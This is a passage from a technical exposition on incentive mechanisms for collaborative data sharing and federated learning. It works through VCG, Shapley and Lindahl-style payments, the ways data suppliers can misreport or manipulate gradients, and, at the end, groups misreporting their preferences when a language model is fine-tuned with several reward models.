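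A supplier's VCG payment includes the value that the other parties report, and the proof that truthful reporting is optimal requires that the supplier can't change those reports. When users rely on the supplier to tell them how good its data are, it can raise their valuations, and so its own payment, by exaggerating.

### A supplier with copied data

Suppose supplier R has a dataset that costs 2 to contribute, and supplier S has one that costs 4. As in the three-supplier example, users value a model trained on one dataset at 10 and a model trained on two at 16. But S's records may be copies of R's, in which case they would add nothing, and only S knows whether they are.

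If S's data are original, the best plan uses both suppliers and has a surplus of 10. If they are copies, the best plan uses R alone, for a surplus of 8, and adding S would lower the surplus to 4. When S claims that its data are original, its VCG payment is 16 − 2 − 8 = 6. S gains 2 whether or not the claim is true, so it will lie if its data are copies.

If the coordinator knew that S's cost was 4, it could pay S exactly 4, and S would gain nothing by lying. Procaccia and colleagues' pay-what-you-contribute rule works this way.

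This solution fails if the cost is private too. Suppose S's cost could be anything from 3 to 5. As with A's payments earlier, S must receive a single amount, p, whenever the coordinator uses its data, and a single amount, q, whenever it doesn't. If S has original data and a cost of 5, it should take part, so p − q must be at least 5. If S has copies and a cost of 3, it should stay out, so p − q can be at most 3. No payments meet both conditions. Bayesian truthfulness doesn't help, because S is the only party with private information.

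If the coordinator's only information about quality is S's report, the best it can do is ignore that report. Suppose the data are original with probability 3/4, so they add 4.5 on average. The coordinator should then offer S 4.5. At that price it will sometimes buy copies, and it will fail to buy original data that cost S 4.8 to contribute.

### Why efficient truthful rules generally do not exist

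Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that when valuations are interdependent and private information has several dimensions, there is normally no efficient rule that is Bayesian truthful. They assumed quasi-linear utility and private information that is independent across parties. The result holds even without requiring a balanced budget or voluntary participation, so outside money can't solve the problem.

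One of their theorems covers S. No efficient Bayesian truthful rule exists if a party has private information about its own payoff, such as its cost, and separate private information that affects only others but matters for the best plan. S gains the same amount from any given report whether its data are original or copied, so its choice of report can't reveal the data's quality, and the plan can't depend on that quality.

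A party that both supplies data and uses the model does care about the quality of its data, but usually not in the same proportions as everyone else. Suppose a group of banks can train either a credit-card model or a mortgage model, and one bank alone knows how good its own data are for each. The other banks together gain three times as much as this bank from the card model, and as much as it does from the mortgage model.

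| Bank's gain, card model | Bank's gain, mortgage model | Total gain, card model | Total gain, mortgage model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Mortgage |
| 4 | 7 | 16 | 14 | Card |

In the bottom row, the bank prefers the mortgage model by 3. It will report honestly only if it receives at least 3 more when the group trains the card model. In the top row, the bank prefers the mortgage model by only 2, so it would claim to be in the bottom row to get the extra 3.

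In the working-paper version, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) gave the exact condition for avoiding this conflict. Let a_k be the effect of a party's information about plan k on its own value, and b_k the effect on everyone's total value. An efficient truthful rule requires

a_k / a_l = b_k / b_l

for any two plans k and l that the rule might choose. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the bank and 2 for the group. The condition holds when information affects only its owner, or when it affects everyone equally. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence.

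If each party's information is a single number, the ratios don't have to match. It is enough that, as the number rises, the plans that become more attractive to the party are also the ones that become more attractive to the group. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) gives a case where this condition fails. An asset is worth 2θ to its owner and 4θ − 2 to a buyer, and only the owner knows θ. The owner should sell when θ is above 1, but the higher θ is, the more the owner wants to keep the asset. An owner with θ = 1.5 will sell only for 3 or more, and an owner with θ = 0.5, who should keep the asset, would also sell at that price. A hospital deciding whether to sell exclusive rights to its records could be in this position.

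*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) describes a stronger result from 2006. If honesty must still be best for a party that knows everyone else's information, then in general the only deterministic rules that meet this requirement choose the same plan whatever the parties report.

Jehiel and Moldovanu considered independence their most restrictive assumption. It is doubtful in joint training, because two hospitals that treat the same disease should have similar records. A coordinator that could see both R's and S's data would spot the copies at once, but in federated learning it can see the model and not the data.

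### Payments after the parties see the result

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, pointed out that the impossibility results assume that parties never observe what they gain from the chosen plan. Mezzetti's mechanism has two rounds of reports. The parties first report their private information, and the coordinator chooses the plan that looks best. After seeing the result, the parties report what it was actually worth to them. Each party then receives a Groves payment based on the others' second-round reports.

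In the example, the coordinator would pay S the value that users actually get from the model, minus R's cost of 2, minus the surplus of 8 that would be available without S. If S's data are original, the payment is 16 − 2 − 8 = 6. If they are copies, it is 10 − 2 − 8 = 0, and S loses whatever it spent on contributing. S therefore takes part only if its data are original and its cost is below 6, which is the efficient outcome.

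The value that users observe may be partly random, as long as it is right on average and the parties don't mind risk. Honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because one party's lie in the first round can give another a reason to lie. In Mezzetti's two simplest examples, the budget also balances and both parties are willing to take part. However, *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives a trading example in which this mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees voluntary participation.

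The coordinator would withhold the suppliers' payments until users had tried the trained model. A bank learns the value of a credit-risk model only as loans come due, which could take years. A test on held-out examples is much faster, but it measures accuracy, which the coordinator would have to convert into a monetary value.

The mechanism is vulnerable at the final report, where a user loses nothing by lying because its reported gain affects the suppliers' payments but not its own. If Y overstates its gain by 4, S receives 4 more and could secretly give Y half. A user that competes with S could instead claim that the model was worthless. Suppliers have a reason to be honest in the first round only if they expect users to be honest in the second.

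Nath and colleagues designed a mechanism for repeated decisions that makes honesty in the second round strictly better than lying. It requires the coordinator to keep the first-round reports secret. Without secrecy, if the coordinator fined users whenever their reported gains differed from what the suppliers' claims imply, a user could avoid the fine by repeating the implied figure instead of reporting what it saw. Even with secrecy, such a fine would punish an honest user if a supplier had lied.

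### Testing data on delivery

The coordinator can check the data itself instead of relying on users' reports. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) study a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity. The quality of a seller's data is measured by V, the variance of one sample, so n samples give an error of about V/n. The buyer minimises β × error + payment, where β is the weight it puts on accuracy. It chooses the seller with the lowest price per unit of information, which is the price per sample × V, and pays that seller the runner-up's price per unit of information.

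Suppose β is 900. One seller has a cost of 1 per sample and a V of 4, and a rival has a cost of 3 and a V of 3. Their scores are 4 and 9, so the buyer pays the cheaper seller 9/4 = 2.25 per sample. At that price the buyer wants 40 samples, for a total of 90, and the seller gains 50.

If the buyer had to take the seller's word for V, the seller could claim it was 2. The price would double to 4.5 and the buyer would order only 20 samples, again for a total of 90. The seller would spend 20 instead of 40 and make a profit of 70, while the buyer's true error would double from 0.1 to 0.2.

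Hu and colleagues let the buyer estimate quality from the delivered data and cancel the contract if the seller's claim seems too high given that estimate. This resembles the penalty for undelivered capacity in PVCG, but an honest seller could fail the test by chance, so the test has to be lenient. They prove that a seller does approximately best by claiming slightly lower quality than it has and adding a small markup to its price. The understatement and the markup both shrink to zero as the number of samples grows.

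The aim is to give the buyer the best trade-off between accuracy and spending, not to maximise surplus. In the example, an extra sample really costs 1, not 2.25, so surplus is highest at 60 samples. Buying only 40 loses 10 in surplus. The buyer also has to see the data or a reliable summary of them, and a simple variance check would miss duplicated rows.

### A validation set that suppliers cannot see

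Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, test the model instead. The coordinator holds a validation set, T, of examples that the suppliers never see. The value of a dataset D is

v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T),

which measures how much more probable the validation set looks to a model that has learned from D. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with probabilities for its parameters and updates them as it sees data.

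Sim and colleagues call a reward truthful if, given what the supplier knows, no other dataset has a higher expected reward than its true one. The reward is strictly truthful if every dataset that would produce a different model has a lower expected reward. The "true" dataset is the one that best captures the supplier's knowledge, so the supplier may remove errors before submitting it.

Suppose a hospital has one patient record, which is positive for some disease, and the validation set is one other patient. A model that initially treats every disease rate as equally likely gives the second patient a 1/2 chance of being positive, which rises to 2/3 after training on the hospital's record. If the hospital submits ten copies of the record, the estimate rises to 11/12.

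| Submission | Value if patient is positive | Value if patient is negative | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.29 | −0.41 | 0.06 |
| Ten copies | 0.61 | −1.79 | −0.19 |

The hospital believes the chance is 2/3, so it expects to lose by submitting copies. The logarithm heavily penalises a model that is confident and wrong.

The coordinator then pays each supplier a semivalue, which is a weighted average of what its data add to every possible group of the other suppliers. The Shapley value is one example. The main result is that honest submission is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that honesty maximises a supplier's expected semivalue if the others are honest. The proof writes each addition as the group's value with the supplier's data minus its value without them. Honest data maximise the expected value of the first term, and the supplier can't affect the second.

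Sim and colleagues tested the rewards on four prediction tasks, including heart disease and the output of a power plant, with three suppliers in the main experiments. One supplier tried sharing only half its data, adding noise to the outputs or the inputs, submitting three copies of its data, and injecting mislabelled synthetic examples. Honesty earned the highest reward on every task, except when the validation set was noisy enough. In that case, withholding or corrupting data made the model less confident, and a less confident model fit the noisy examples better.

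The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers only Bayesian models, and the suppliers must agree on the model and its starting probabilities.
- Suppliers must trust the coordinator with their data and can't register under several names.
- Any scaling of the rewards to fit a budget must be fixed before the suppliers submit. When the coordinator also capped rewards, three copies earned as much as honest data in one test.

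A coordinator without a validation set can hold back part of each supplier's data and test the other suppliers' data against it. It must not test a supplier on its own held-back data, because the supplier could tailor the rest to match. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) also compares suppliers' data with one another. Its method is meant to make honesty the supplier's best strategy and to make supplying more data strictly better for the supplier. Each goal is easy to meet alone. A flat fee gives no reason to lie, and a payment per row rewards quantity, though it also rewards duplicates.

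Sim and colleagues aim for fair rewards and honesty rather than maximum surplus, and the rewards don't depend on suppliers' costs. In one test, a supplier with 300 new data points had a Shapley value of 0.049, while a supplier whose 250 points all duplicated another supplier's had 0.042. A coordinator maximising surplus would leave out the duplicates if they cost anything to contribute.

### Manipulated gradients

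In federated learning, suppliers submit model updates rather than datasets, and they can manipulate those updates. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, study this in a setting with no central server. Each party repeatedly averages its model with its neighbours' models, then adjusts it using a gradient, the direction that most quickly changes the error on its own data. A party can exaggerate its gradient to pull the shared model towards its own data, or add noise to make its rivals' models worse.

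Suppose five hospitals want to estimate an average, and the true figure is 10 at one hospital and 0 at the other four. Honest training converges to 2. If the hospital with 10 multiplies its gradients by 6, the result moves to 6. Its own squared error falls from 64 to 16, but the average squared error across all five hospitals rises from 16 to 32.

Chen and Wang's payment rule compares neighbours after every round. If θ_t is a party's model in round t, each party calculates

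Δ = ‖θ_{t+1} − 2θ_t + θ_{t−1}‖²

for itself and each neighbour. This measures how much the party's latest step differs from its previous one, and exaggerated gradients tend to make it larger. The party with the larger Δ pays the other C_t times the difference. With Δs of 9 and 4 and a C_t of 0.5, the payment is 2.5. Both parties have seen the models, so each can check the amount, and every payment goes to another party, so the budget balances.

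The payment rate C_t rises over time because the training steps get smaller. Chen and Wang prove that, with this rate, the amount of manipulation worth attempting shrinks to zero and a party's total gain from it stays bounded however long training lasts. Honesty is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium. The models converge to the one with the lowest average error, even if parties manipulate whenever they gain from it. When each party's error function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, the squared distance to that model shrinks at least in proportion to 1/T^v after T rounds, where v is between 1/2 and 2/3. With v = 0.55, a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound by a factor of about 13. For convex functions in general, the average excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1−v).

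Chen and Wang also trained neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. Five parties communicated in a ring, and two of them could manipulate their gradients. Without payments, those two gained by manipulating, which made the models worse. Large enough payments made honesty the best choice, and the payment rule reduced the damage to the models. The theorems don't cover these results, because they assume convex error functions and those of neural networks are not convex.

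The rule doesn't cover parties that want to wreck the model, and Chen and Wang note that such a party could earn money by sending tiny gradients. Stronger protection against manipulation also requires larger payments, which might discourage parties from joining. An honest hospital with unusual patients could have to pay its neighbours, because the rule measures how abruptly a model changes, whatever the reason.

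The rule is designed to minimise the average error across all parties. This maximises surplus only if costs are fixed and a given reduction in error is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If accuracy were worth six times as much to the hospital with 10 as to each of the others, the surplus-maximising estimate would be 6, the same estimate the hospital obtained by exaggerating.

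## Maximum surplus or reward for contribution

Sim and colleagues use the Shapley value, which is the average amount a supplier's data add to the model's value across all the orders in which suppliers could join the group. Rewarding suppliers this way can conflict with maximising surplus even when everyone is honest.

### Shapley shares for three suppliers

Suppose the coordinator in the three-supplier example charges X and Y everything the model is worth to them and splits the money by Shapley value among the suppliers who contribute. If all three contribute, the model is worth 19. The datasets are interchangeable, so each supplier receives 19/3, or about 6.33. This is the average of the 10 that a dataset adds when it comes first, the 6 it adds when it comes second and the 3 it adds when it comes last.

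| Other contributors | C's share | C's gain after its cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| One | 8 | 3 |
| Two | 6.33 | 1.33 |

C does best by contributing, whatever the others do. The same is true of A and B, whose costs are lower, so all three contribute and the surplus is 8 instead of 10. C's dataset adds only 3 to the model's value. The other 3.33 of C's share comes out of A's and B's shares, which would each have been 8 without C. The outcome is not Pareto efficient, because all three would be better off if A and B each paid C 1 to stay out.

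The coordinator could avoid the waste by applying the Shapley value to surplus instead of value. The calculation then credits each group of suppliers with the largest surplus it could reach, leaving out any member whose data cost too much. A, B and C gain 5, 3 and 2, each about 0.67 more than before, and C gets its 2 for not supplying data.

But this version requires the coordinator to know the suppliers' costs. If C claimed a cost of 4.1 instead of 5, the coordinator would still use A and B and leave C's data unused, but C's reward would rise from 2 to 2.6.

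### The case for each side

The argument for maximizing surplus is that for any split of a surplus of 8 that the suppliers would accept, some split of a surplus of 10 gives each of them more. On this view, fairness can justify adjusting the payments but never training on data that cost more than they are worth.

One argument for rewarding contribution is that partners can count the records each of them supplied but can't observe one another's costs or valuations. A bank that supplies most of the data may leave if a rival receives the same model, and a plan that partners reject produces no surplus. Shapley payments also need no cost reports, because each supplier can privately compare its share with its own cost. The payments always add up to the model's value, so the project needs no outside money. Any extra data they attract may benefit people outside the project.

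### Personalised prices

Lindahl prices, named after the economist Erik Lindahl, are a long-established way to decide who pays what when the goal is efficiency. Everyone receives the same amount of a non-rival good, but each user pays its own price per unit, equal to the value of one more unit to that user. Everyone then wants the same amount, and if the prices add up to the marginal cost, that amount satisfies Samuelson's condition.

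Partners P and Q, from the free-riding example, each value a model trained on T units at 12√T. P can collect data for 2 per unit and Q for 3. If each pays 1 per unit, both want 36 units, which is the amount that maximizes the surplus. P collects them all, and Q pays P 36. Each partner gains 36, so the total surplus is 72.

Q can gain more by pretending to value the model half as much as it does. One more unit would then appear to be worth 3/√T to Q, and the best total would appear to be 20.25 units. Q's price would fall to 0.67 per unit, and its gain would rise from 36 to 40.5. P's gain would fall to 27 and the surplus to 67.5.

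In 1979 the economist Leonid Hurwicz published rules under which Lindahl prices arise in a Nash equilibrium. Parties send messages about prices and quantities, and the price each party pays does not depend on its own messages. Alkarmi and colleagues base their surplus-maximising mechanism on this work.

### Three hospitals choosing how long to train

Tang and Wong, in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021), apply the idea to organisations that train together under a deadline. Each round lasts as long as the slowest organisation takes, so running faster than the others wastes money. The group therefore only has to decide the number of rounds.

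Each organisation sends the server the number of rounds it wants and a price per round. The server sets the number of rounds to the average request. The organisations are arranged in a circle, and each one receives, per round, the price named by the next organisation minus the price named by the one after that. These payments add up to zero, so the budget always balances.

Suppose three hospitals choose r, the number of training rounds in hundreds, up to a maximum of 10. Net of computing costs, the marginal value of training is 2 − r for hospital 1, 4 − r for hospital 2 and 9 − r for hospital 3. Without payments, they would want r to be 2, 4 and 9, respectively. The marginal values add up to 15 − 3r, so the surplus is largest at r = 5. If the hospitals name prices of −1, 3 and 0, the payments are as follows.

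| Hospital | Preferred r without payments | Payment received per unit of r | Total payment at r = 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 9 | −4 | −20 | 12.5 |

With these payments, all three hospitals want r to be 5. Such an equilibrium is efficient. Each hospital treats its payment rate as fixed and asks for whatever moves the average to its preferred r, so in equilibrium the same r must be best for all of them. That r therefore maximises the sum of their gains, and because the payments cancel in that sum, it also maximises the surplus.

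Tang and Wong claim that every equilibrium is efficient, but their mechanism doesn't allow requests below zero or above the largest feasible number of rounds, and these limits create inefficient equilibria. Suppose all three hospitals name the same price, so there are no payments, and hospital 1 requests 0 rounds, hospital 2 requests 2 and hospital 3 requests 10. The average is 4 rounds, which hospital 2 likes best. Hospital 1 wants fewer rounds but can't request less than 0, and hospital 3 wants more but can't request more than 10. No hospital can change its own payment rate, so none gains by changing its messages. The surplus is 36, while the maximum is 37.5.

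The hospitals don't know one another's values, so they also need a way to find the good equilibrium. In Tang and Wong's algorithm, they exchange messages repeatedly. In each step, a hospital moves its requested number of rounds towards the number it would choose at current prices, and adjusts its price message according to the gap between two other hospitals' requests. The price adjustments raise payments to hospitals that request too little training and lower payments to those that request too much. The adjustments continue until the requests agree, so the algorithm would not stop at the equilibrium with r = 4.

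Tang, Peng and Wong (2024), in *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, removed the central server and found that organisations would still keep to the agreement during training, because they are paid for each round that takes place. Hospital 1 receives exactly enough per round to make r = 5 its best choice, so if it slowed the training down, it would lose more in payments than it saved in computing. In a test on Ethereum, a public blockchain, exchanging messages took tens of minutes, while a typical training project takes one to ten days.

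### Sharing the cost of data

Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, in *Incentives in Federated Learning* (2023), use a simpler payment based on a public-goods mechanism from 2000. Each partner receives

b × (its own data cost − the average data cost of the other partners),

where b is a rate between 0 and 1. A partner that spends more than the others receives a subsidy, and one that spends less pays a tax. The payments add up to zero.

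The rule lowers each partner's cost of collecting data. If P and Q both had a cost of 2 per unit, the rate for two partners would be 1/2, so each would bear only 1 of the cost of another unit. They would keep collecting until one more unit was worth 1 to each of them, which happens at the optimum of 36 units. With n partners who have equal costs, the rate is 1 − 1/n.

With P's cost at 2 and Q's at 3, their formula gives a rate of 0.4. P then collects 25 units and Q none, for a surplus of 70 out of a possible 72. Their efficiency theorem doesn't cover this outcome, because it applies only when every partner contributes. The theorem is also too broad as stated, because an equilibrium in which partners with different costs all contribute can't have the largest surplus. The rule assumes that only the total amount of data matters, so moving collection from a higher-cost partner to a lower-cost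 one saves money without changing the model.

In their experiments, every partner had the same cost per image. The rule raised the average gain by about 2% with ten partners on MNIST (handwritten digits) and by about 4% with a hundred partners on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The comparison was with partners choosing their own contributions without payments. Having everyone contribute all their data did worse than both. The coordinator must know the costs to calculate the payments, which Murhekar and colleagues consider reasonable for work such as labelling public images.

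### The reciprocity rule

Two years later, Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, put fairness first. Under their rule, a partner's payment is its Shapley share of the model's total value minus the value it gets from using the model itself:

payment to i = φ_i − a_i,

where φ_i is the Shapley share and a_i is the model's value to partner i. Its total benefit, before costs, is then exactly φ_i. The payments balance because the shares add up to the total value. They called this property reciprocity.

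With P and Q, the rule increases the amount of data but overshoots the optimum.

| Arrangement | P's data | Q's data | P's gain | Q's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Shapley payments | 32.1 | 8.5 | 45.3 | 18.0 | 63.2 |
| Lindahl prices | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Shapley payments recover about half the surplus lost to free riding. They give P a much larger gain than Q, which seems fair because P collects most of the data. Under Lindahl prices, P collects all the data and gains no more than Q. But under Shapley payments, Q collects 8.5 units that P could have collected more cheaply, and together they collect more than the optimum of 36. If Q instead paid P 50 to collect the 36 units, P would gain 50 and Q 22, both more than under the Shapley rule.

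*You Get What You Give* applies the Shapley value to contributions of data, but *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) argues that the Shapley value assumes resources that can't be copied, whereas data and models can be. The latter paper proposes a mechanism that balances the benefits any two parties give each other. A coordinator that achieved this balance by withholding part of the model from someone would reduce the total surplus.

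### Comparing the two rules

Alkarmi and colleagues compared the Shapley rule with a version of the Hurwicz mechanism, which they call the Externality mechanism. In their model, party i's payoff from using the model is

a_i = 1 − D_i^(−β), with D_i = 1 + sum over all parties j of w_ij·s_j.

Here s_j is the amount of data party j contributes, and w_ij measures how useful that data is to party i. A party's own data has a weight of 1. The exponent β is between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the payoff rises with more data. Each unit of data costs party i γ_i.

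The Shapley payment is φ_i − a_i, as above. The Externality payment is

γ_i·s_i − β·D_i^(−β−1)·(D_i − 1).

The first term refunds the party's data cost. The second term charges it for all the useful data in the project, including its own, at the value of one more useful unit. This is a Lindahl price, adjusted for how useful each party's data are to the party paying.

Suppose three identical hospitals have data that are equally useful to all, β is 1 and each unit of data costs 3/16. The surplus is largest when each hospital contributes 1 unit. D_i is then 4 and one more unit is worth 1/16 to each hospital, so the refund and the charge are both 3/16 and cancel. Each hospital gains 9/16, for a total surplus of about 1.69.

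The Shapley rule overpays for extra data at this point. One more unit from a hospital adds 0.75 to total value if the hospital comes first, 0.33 if it comes second and 0.19 if it comes last. Only the last figure applies to the actual project, but the hospital receives the average, 0.42, which is more than twice the cost. Each hospital therefore raises its contribution to about 1.88 units, and the surplus falls to about 1.49.

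Alkarmi and colleagues proved that, in their model, when every party contributes some but not all of its data, the Shapley equilibrium never maximises surplus, and at least one party contributes more than it would at any optimum. This happens because of the same diminishing returns that made C's share too large in the three-supplier example. In simulations with three identical parties, the Shapley rule produced more data and less surplus at every cost and value of β they tried. The gap was largest when β was 0.5 and nearly vanished when it was 0.005.

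### Who would rather train alone

Alkarmi and colleagues also asked whether each party does at least as well as it would by training alone. This is a stricter test than Tang and Wong's, which only requires that no organisation makes a loss.

When the parties are identical, both rules pass. When they differ, the Externality mechanism still passes as long as no one's data harm anyone else and every party contributes some but not all of its data. The proof is easiest to follow when β is 1. A party's gain under the mechanism is then (1 − 1/D_i)², which depends only on how much useful data it can use. A party that trains alone and chooses its best amount of data gains (1 − 1/D)², where D is 1 plus that amount. The formula is the same in both cases, so the party is better off wherever it has more data. The surplus-maximising plan always gives it at least as much data as training alone, because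 the surplus also includes what its data are worth to others.

The Shapley rule can fail this test. Suppose a bank's data help only the bank itself. Its own data would give it a model worth 6, the other banks' data would give it one worth 8, and all the data together one worth 10. If the other banks count as a single party, the bank's data add 6 if it joins first and 2 if it joins last, so its share is the average, 4. It would do better to train alone and keep the 6. If it left, the surplus would fall by 4, because the joint model is worth 4 more to the bank than the one it would train alone. Alkarmi and colleagues found similar failures in simulations where every party's data helped all the others.

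The rules also treat harmful data differently. Under the Externality mechanism, given some technical conditions, a party prefers joining to training alone exactly when its data help the others on balance. Under the Shapley rule, the party's preference also depends on how the others' data affect it. In one simulation, a party whose data did mild harm stayed because the Shapley rule compensated it for the harm it suffered from the others' data. When the party benefited from the others' data, it stayed only if its own data helped them by more than a minimum amount.

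### How unequal the efficient outcome is

Reciprocity can be measured by dividing each party's benefit, including payments but before costs, by its Shapley share. The mechanism's score is the lowest of these ratios. The Shapley rule always scores 1. With P and Q at Lindahl prices, P's benefit is 108 and its Shapley share is 144, so the score is 0.75.

Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the scores for three parties with a data cost of 0.001 per unit and β at 0.02.

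| Usefulness of the parties' data | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Score of the Externality mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unequal, all helpful | 0.995 | 1.390 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Unequal, one harmful link | 0.915 | 3.375 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

In the second case, party 3's data are three times as useful to party 2 as party 2's own data. Party 2 gets 39% more than its Shapley share and party 3 gets 20% less. In the third case, party 2 gets more than three times its share. A partner in party 3's position might well object, even though it is better off than it would be alone, and this is the strongest evidence in the comparison for the reciprocity side.

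They then replaced the payoff formula with the accuracy of real models. Three parties each held 400 MNIST images, spread evenly over the ten digits, and trained a small neural network together for 50 rounds. When an image cost 0.001, all three took part under both rules, and accuracy and surplus were similar. When it cost 0.01, some parties would have left under the Shapley rule. That rule gave slightly higher accuracy because it brought in more data, but the Externality mechanism gave a higher surplus.

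The departures are surprising because, in theory, identical parties never do worse under the Shapley rule than alone. Real accuracy doesn't follow the formula exactly, and contributions under the Shapley rule kept fluctuating, so the test may not have reached an equilibrium. The researchers found the Externality mechanism's equilibrium by training models on many combinations of contributions, rather than having the parties find it by exchanging messages. The test therefore compares the two outcomes, but not how easily real parties could reach them.

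### Splitting data across several accounts

The Shapley rule also gives parties a reason to pose as several suppliers. Suppose A and B contribute one dataset each, and the resulting model is worth 16, so each receives 8. If a model trained on half a dataset is worth 6 and one trained on one and a half is worth 13.5, A can register two accounts with half a dataset each. B's data then add 10, 7.5 or 6, depending on whether B comes first, second or last. B's share falls to the average of these, 7.83, and A's two accounts together receive 8.17.

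Qi and Zhu (2024) proved in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning* that Shapley payments encourage participants to split their data among several accounts. This adds no data, but it slows training because the server has to coordinate more participants. Qi and Zhu's bound on the number of communication rounds grows with the 3/4 power of the number of participants. If ten hospitals, each with 1,000 records, registered every record as a separate participant, the bound would rise by a factor of about 180. They also cite press reports of data marketplaces where one person controlled several accounts.

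They compared this with paying each account only what its data add to everyone else's. A would receive 6 with one account and 5 with two, so it would not split. These payments also give suppliers better incentives when deciding whether to join. In the three-supplier example, C would receive 3 for joining A and B and would stay out, which is efficient. The example also has a second equilibrium, in which A and C contribute and B stays out, with a surplus of 9.

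The drawback is that the payments don't balance. A and B would receive 12 in total for a model worth 16. X and Y could keep the remaining 4, but when the suppliers are also the users, returning the leftover money to them can change what they choose to contribute. If the datasets were useful only together, like those of F and G, the payments would exceed the model's value.

### What an equilibrium mechanism assumes

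The Externality mechanism requires at least three parties to benefit from each dataset. With only two parties, P and Q, and payments that add up to zero, Q pays whatever P receives, so both face the same price. If neither party's messages can affect its own price, neither can affect the shared price, which therefore can't adjust to their values. With a third party, P's price can depend on the messages of the other two. In the three-supplier example, only X and Y use the model, so the mechanism doesn't apply. For projects with two organisations, Tang and Wong suggest adding a fictitious third with no values or costs, but someone still has to choose its messages.

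The participation result also assumes that every party contributes some but not all of its data. It therefore does not apply to P and Q, because Q contributes nothing at the optimum, or to any other group whose parties have equally useful data but different costs.

A larger assumption is that the parties reach the equilibrium. Equilibrium mechanisms can balance the budget without the outside money that Procaccia and colleagues needed for their truthful rule, because each party's messages need only be best given the messages the others actually send. This requirement is natural if the parties know one another's values. If they don't, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and the related results for shared goods apply.

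Those results cover any bargaining procedure, including ones that exchange messages step by step. Tang and Wong's algorithm finds the optimum if every hospital follows its instructions. Suppose hospital 3 acts throughout as if it preferred r = 6 instead of 9. The process settles at r = 4, and hospital 3 pays 8 instead of 20. Its gain rises from 12.5 to 20, while the surplus falls from 37.5 to 36. At the new prices, hospital 3 would like more training, but it doesn't ask for more because it knows its price would rise.

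## Fine-tuning one model for groups with different preferences

In most of the projects so far, the parties wanted a more accurate model and differed over who should supply the data and who should pay. Groups that share a chatbot can also disagree about what it should say. A hospital's lawyers may want cautious answers to patients' questions, while its outreach staff want friendly ones. Each group's private information is then what it wants the model to say.

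Developers often teach a language model people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any answer. They then train the language model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the reward model reduces the need for human ratings, which are slow, costly and inconsistent.

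*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this procedure into a mechanism. A provider offers to fine-tune (train further) one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider announces in advance how it will use the reports to train the model and bill each group.

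### The training objective

A group member's valuation of a model is the average reward of the answers it gives. The provider chooses the model that maximises

sum over groups of (size × valuation per member) − penalty for departing from the starting model.

The penalty measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Developers use such penalties to keep a model from losing its general abilities while training it to increase its reward.

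Suppose two groups of one member each care about a single question with two possible answers. The starting model gives each answer half the time. If the fine-tuned model gives the first answer with probability p, the penalty is 0.25(2p − 1)². Group 1 values the first answer at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, and group 2 values them at 0.4 and 0.6. The objective is then

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) + 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) − 0.25(2p − 1)² = 0.9 + 0.2p − 0.25(2p − 1)².

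Raising p adds value at a rate of 0.2 and increases the penalty at a rate of 2p − 1, so the best p is 0.6. At that p, group 1's valuation is 0.54, group 2's is 0.48 and the penalty is 0.01, for a net total of 1.01.

### Why groups exaggerate

Suppose group 1 reports rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, and there are no payments. The provider then sets p to 0.9. Group 1's true valuation rises from 0.54 to 0.66, but the objective, calculated from true preferences, falls from 1.01 to 0.92. Group 2 has the same reason to exaggerate in the other direction. If both report extremes, their reports cancel out and fine-tuning leaves p at 0.5.

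Sun and colleagues proved that almost any group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that likes all answers equally has no reason to lie. But if a group prefers some answers to others and its lowest reward is above zero, it can gain by reporting a lower reward for its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. If its rewards must add up to a fixed total, it also reports a higher reward for its favourite. A group whose lowest reward is already zero can't do this, but it can usually gain by changing another reward slightly. The proofs assume that the fine-tuned model still has some chance of giving every possible answer.

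### Charging each group for its influence

The provider can't use ordinary VCG payments, because the penalty is not part of any group's valuation. Sun and colleagues count the penalty together with the other groups' valuations. Each group pays

(others' best total without this group) − (others' total under the chosen model),

where both totals subtract the penalty. This is an affine maximiser payment. An affine maximiser chooses the plan with the largest weighted sum of valuations plus a fixed amount for each plan, and here the fixed amount is minus the penalty. The Groves proof still works because no report can change the penalty on a given model.

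Without group 1, the provider would choose a p of 0.4, and group 2's valuation minus the penalty would be 0.51.

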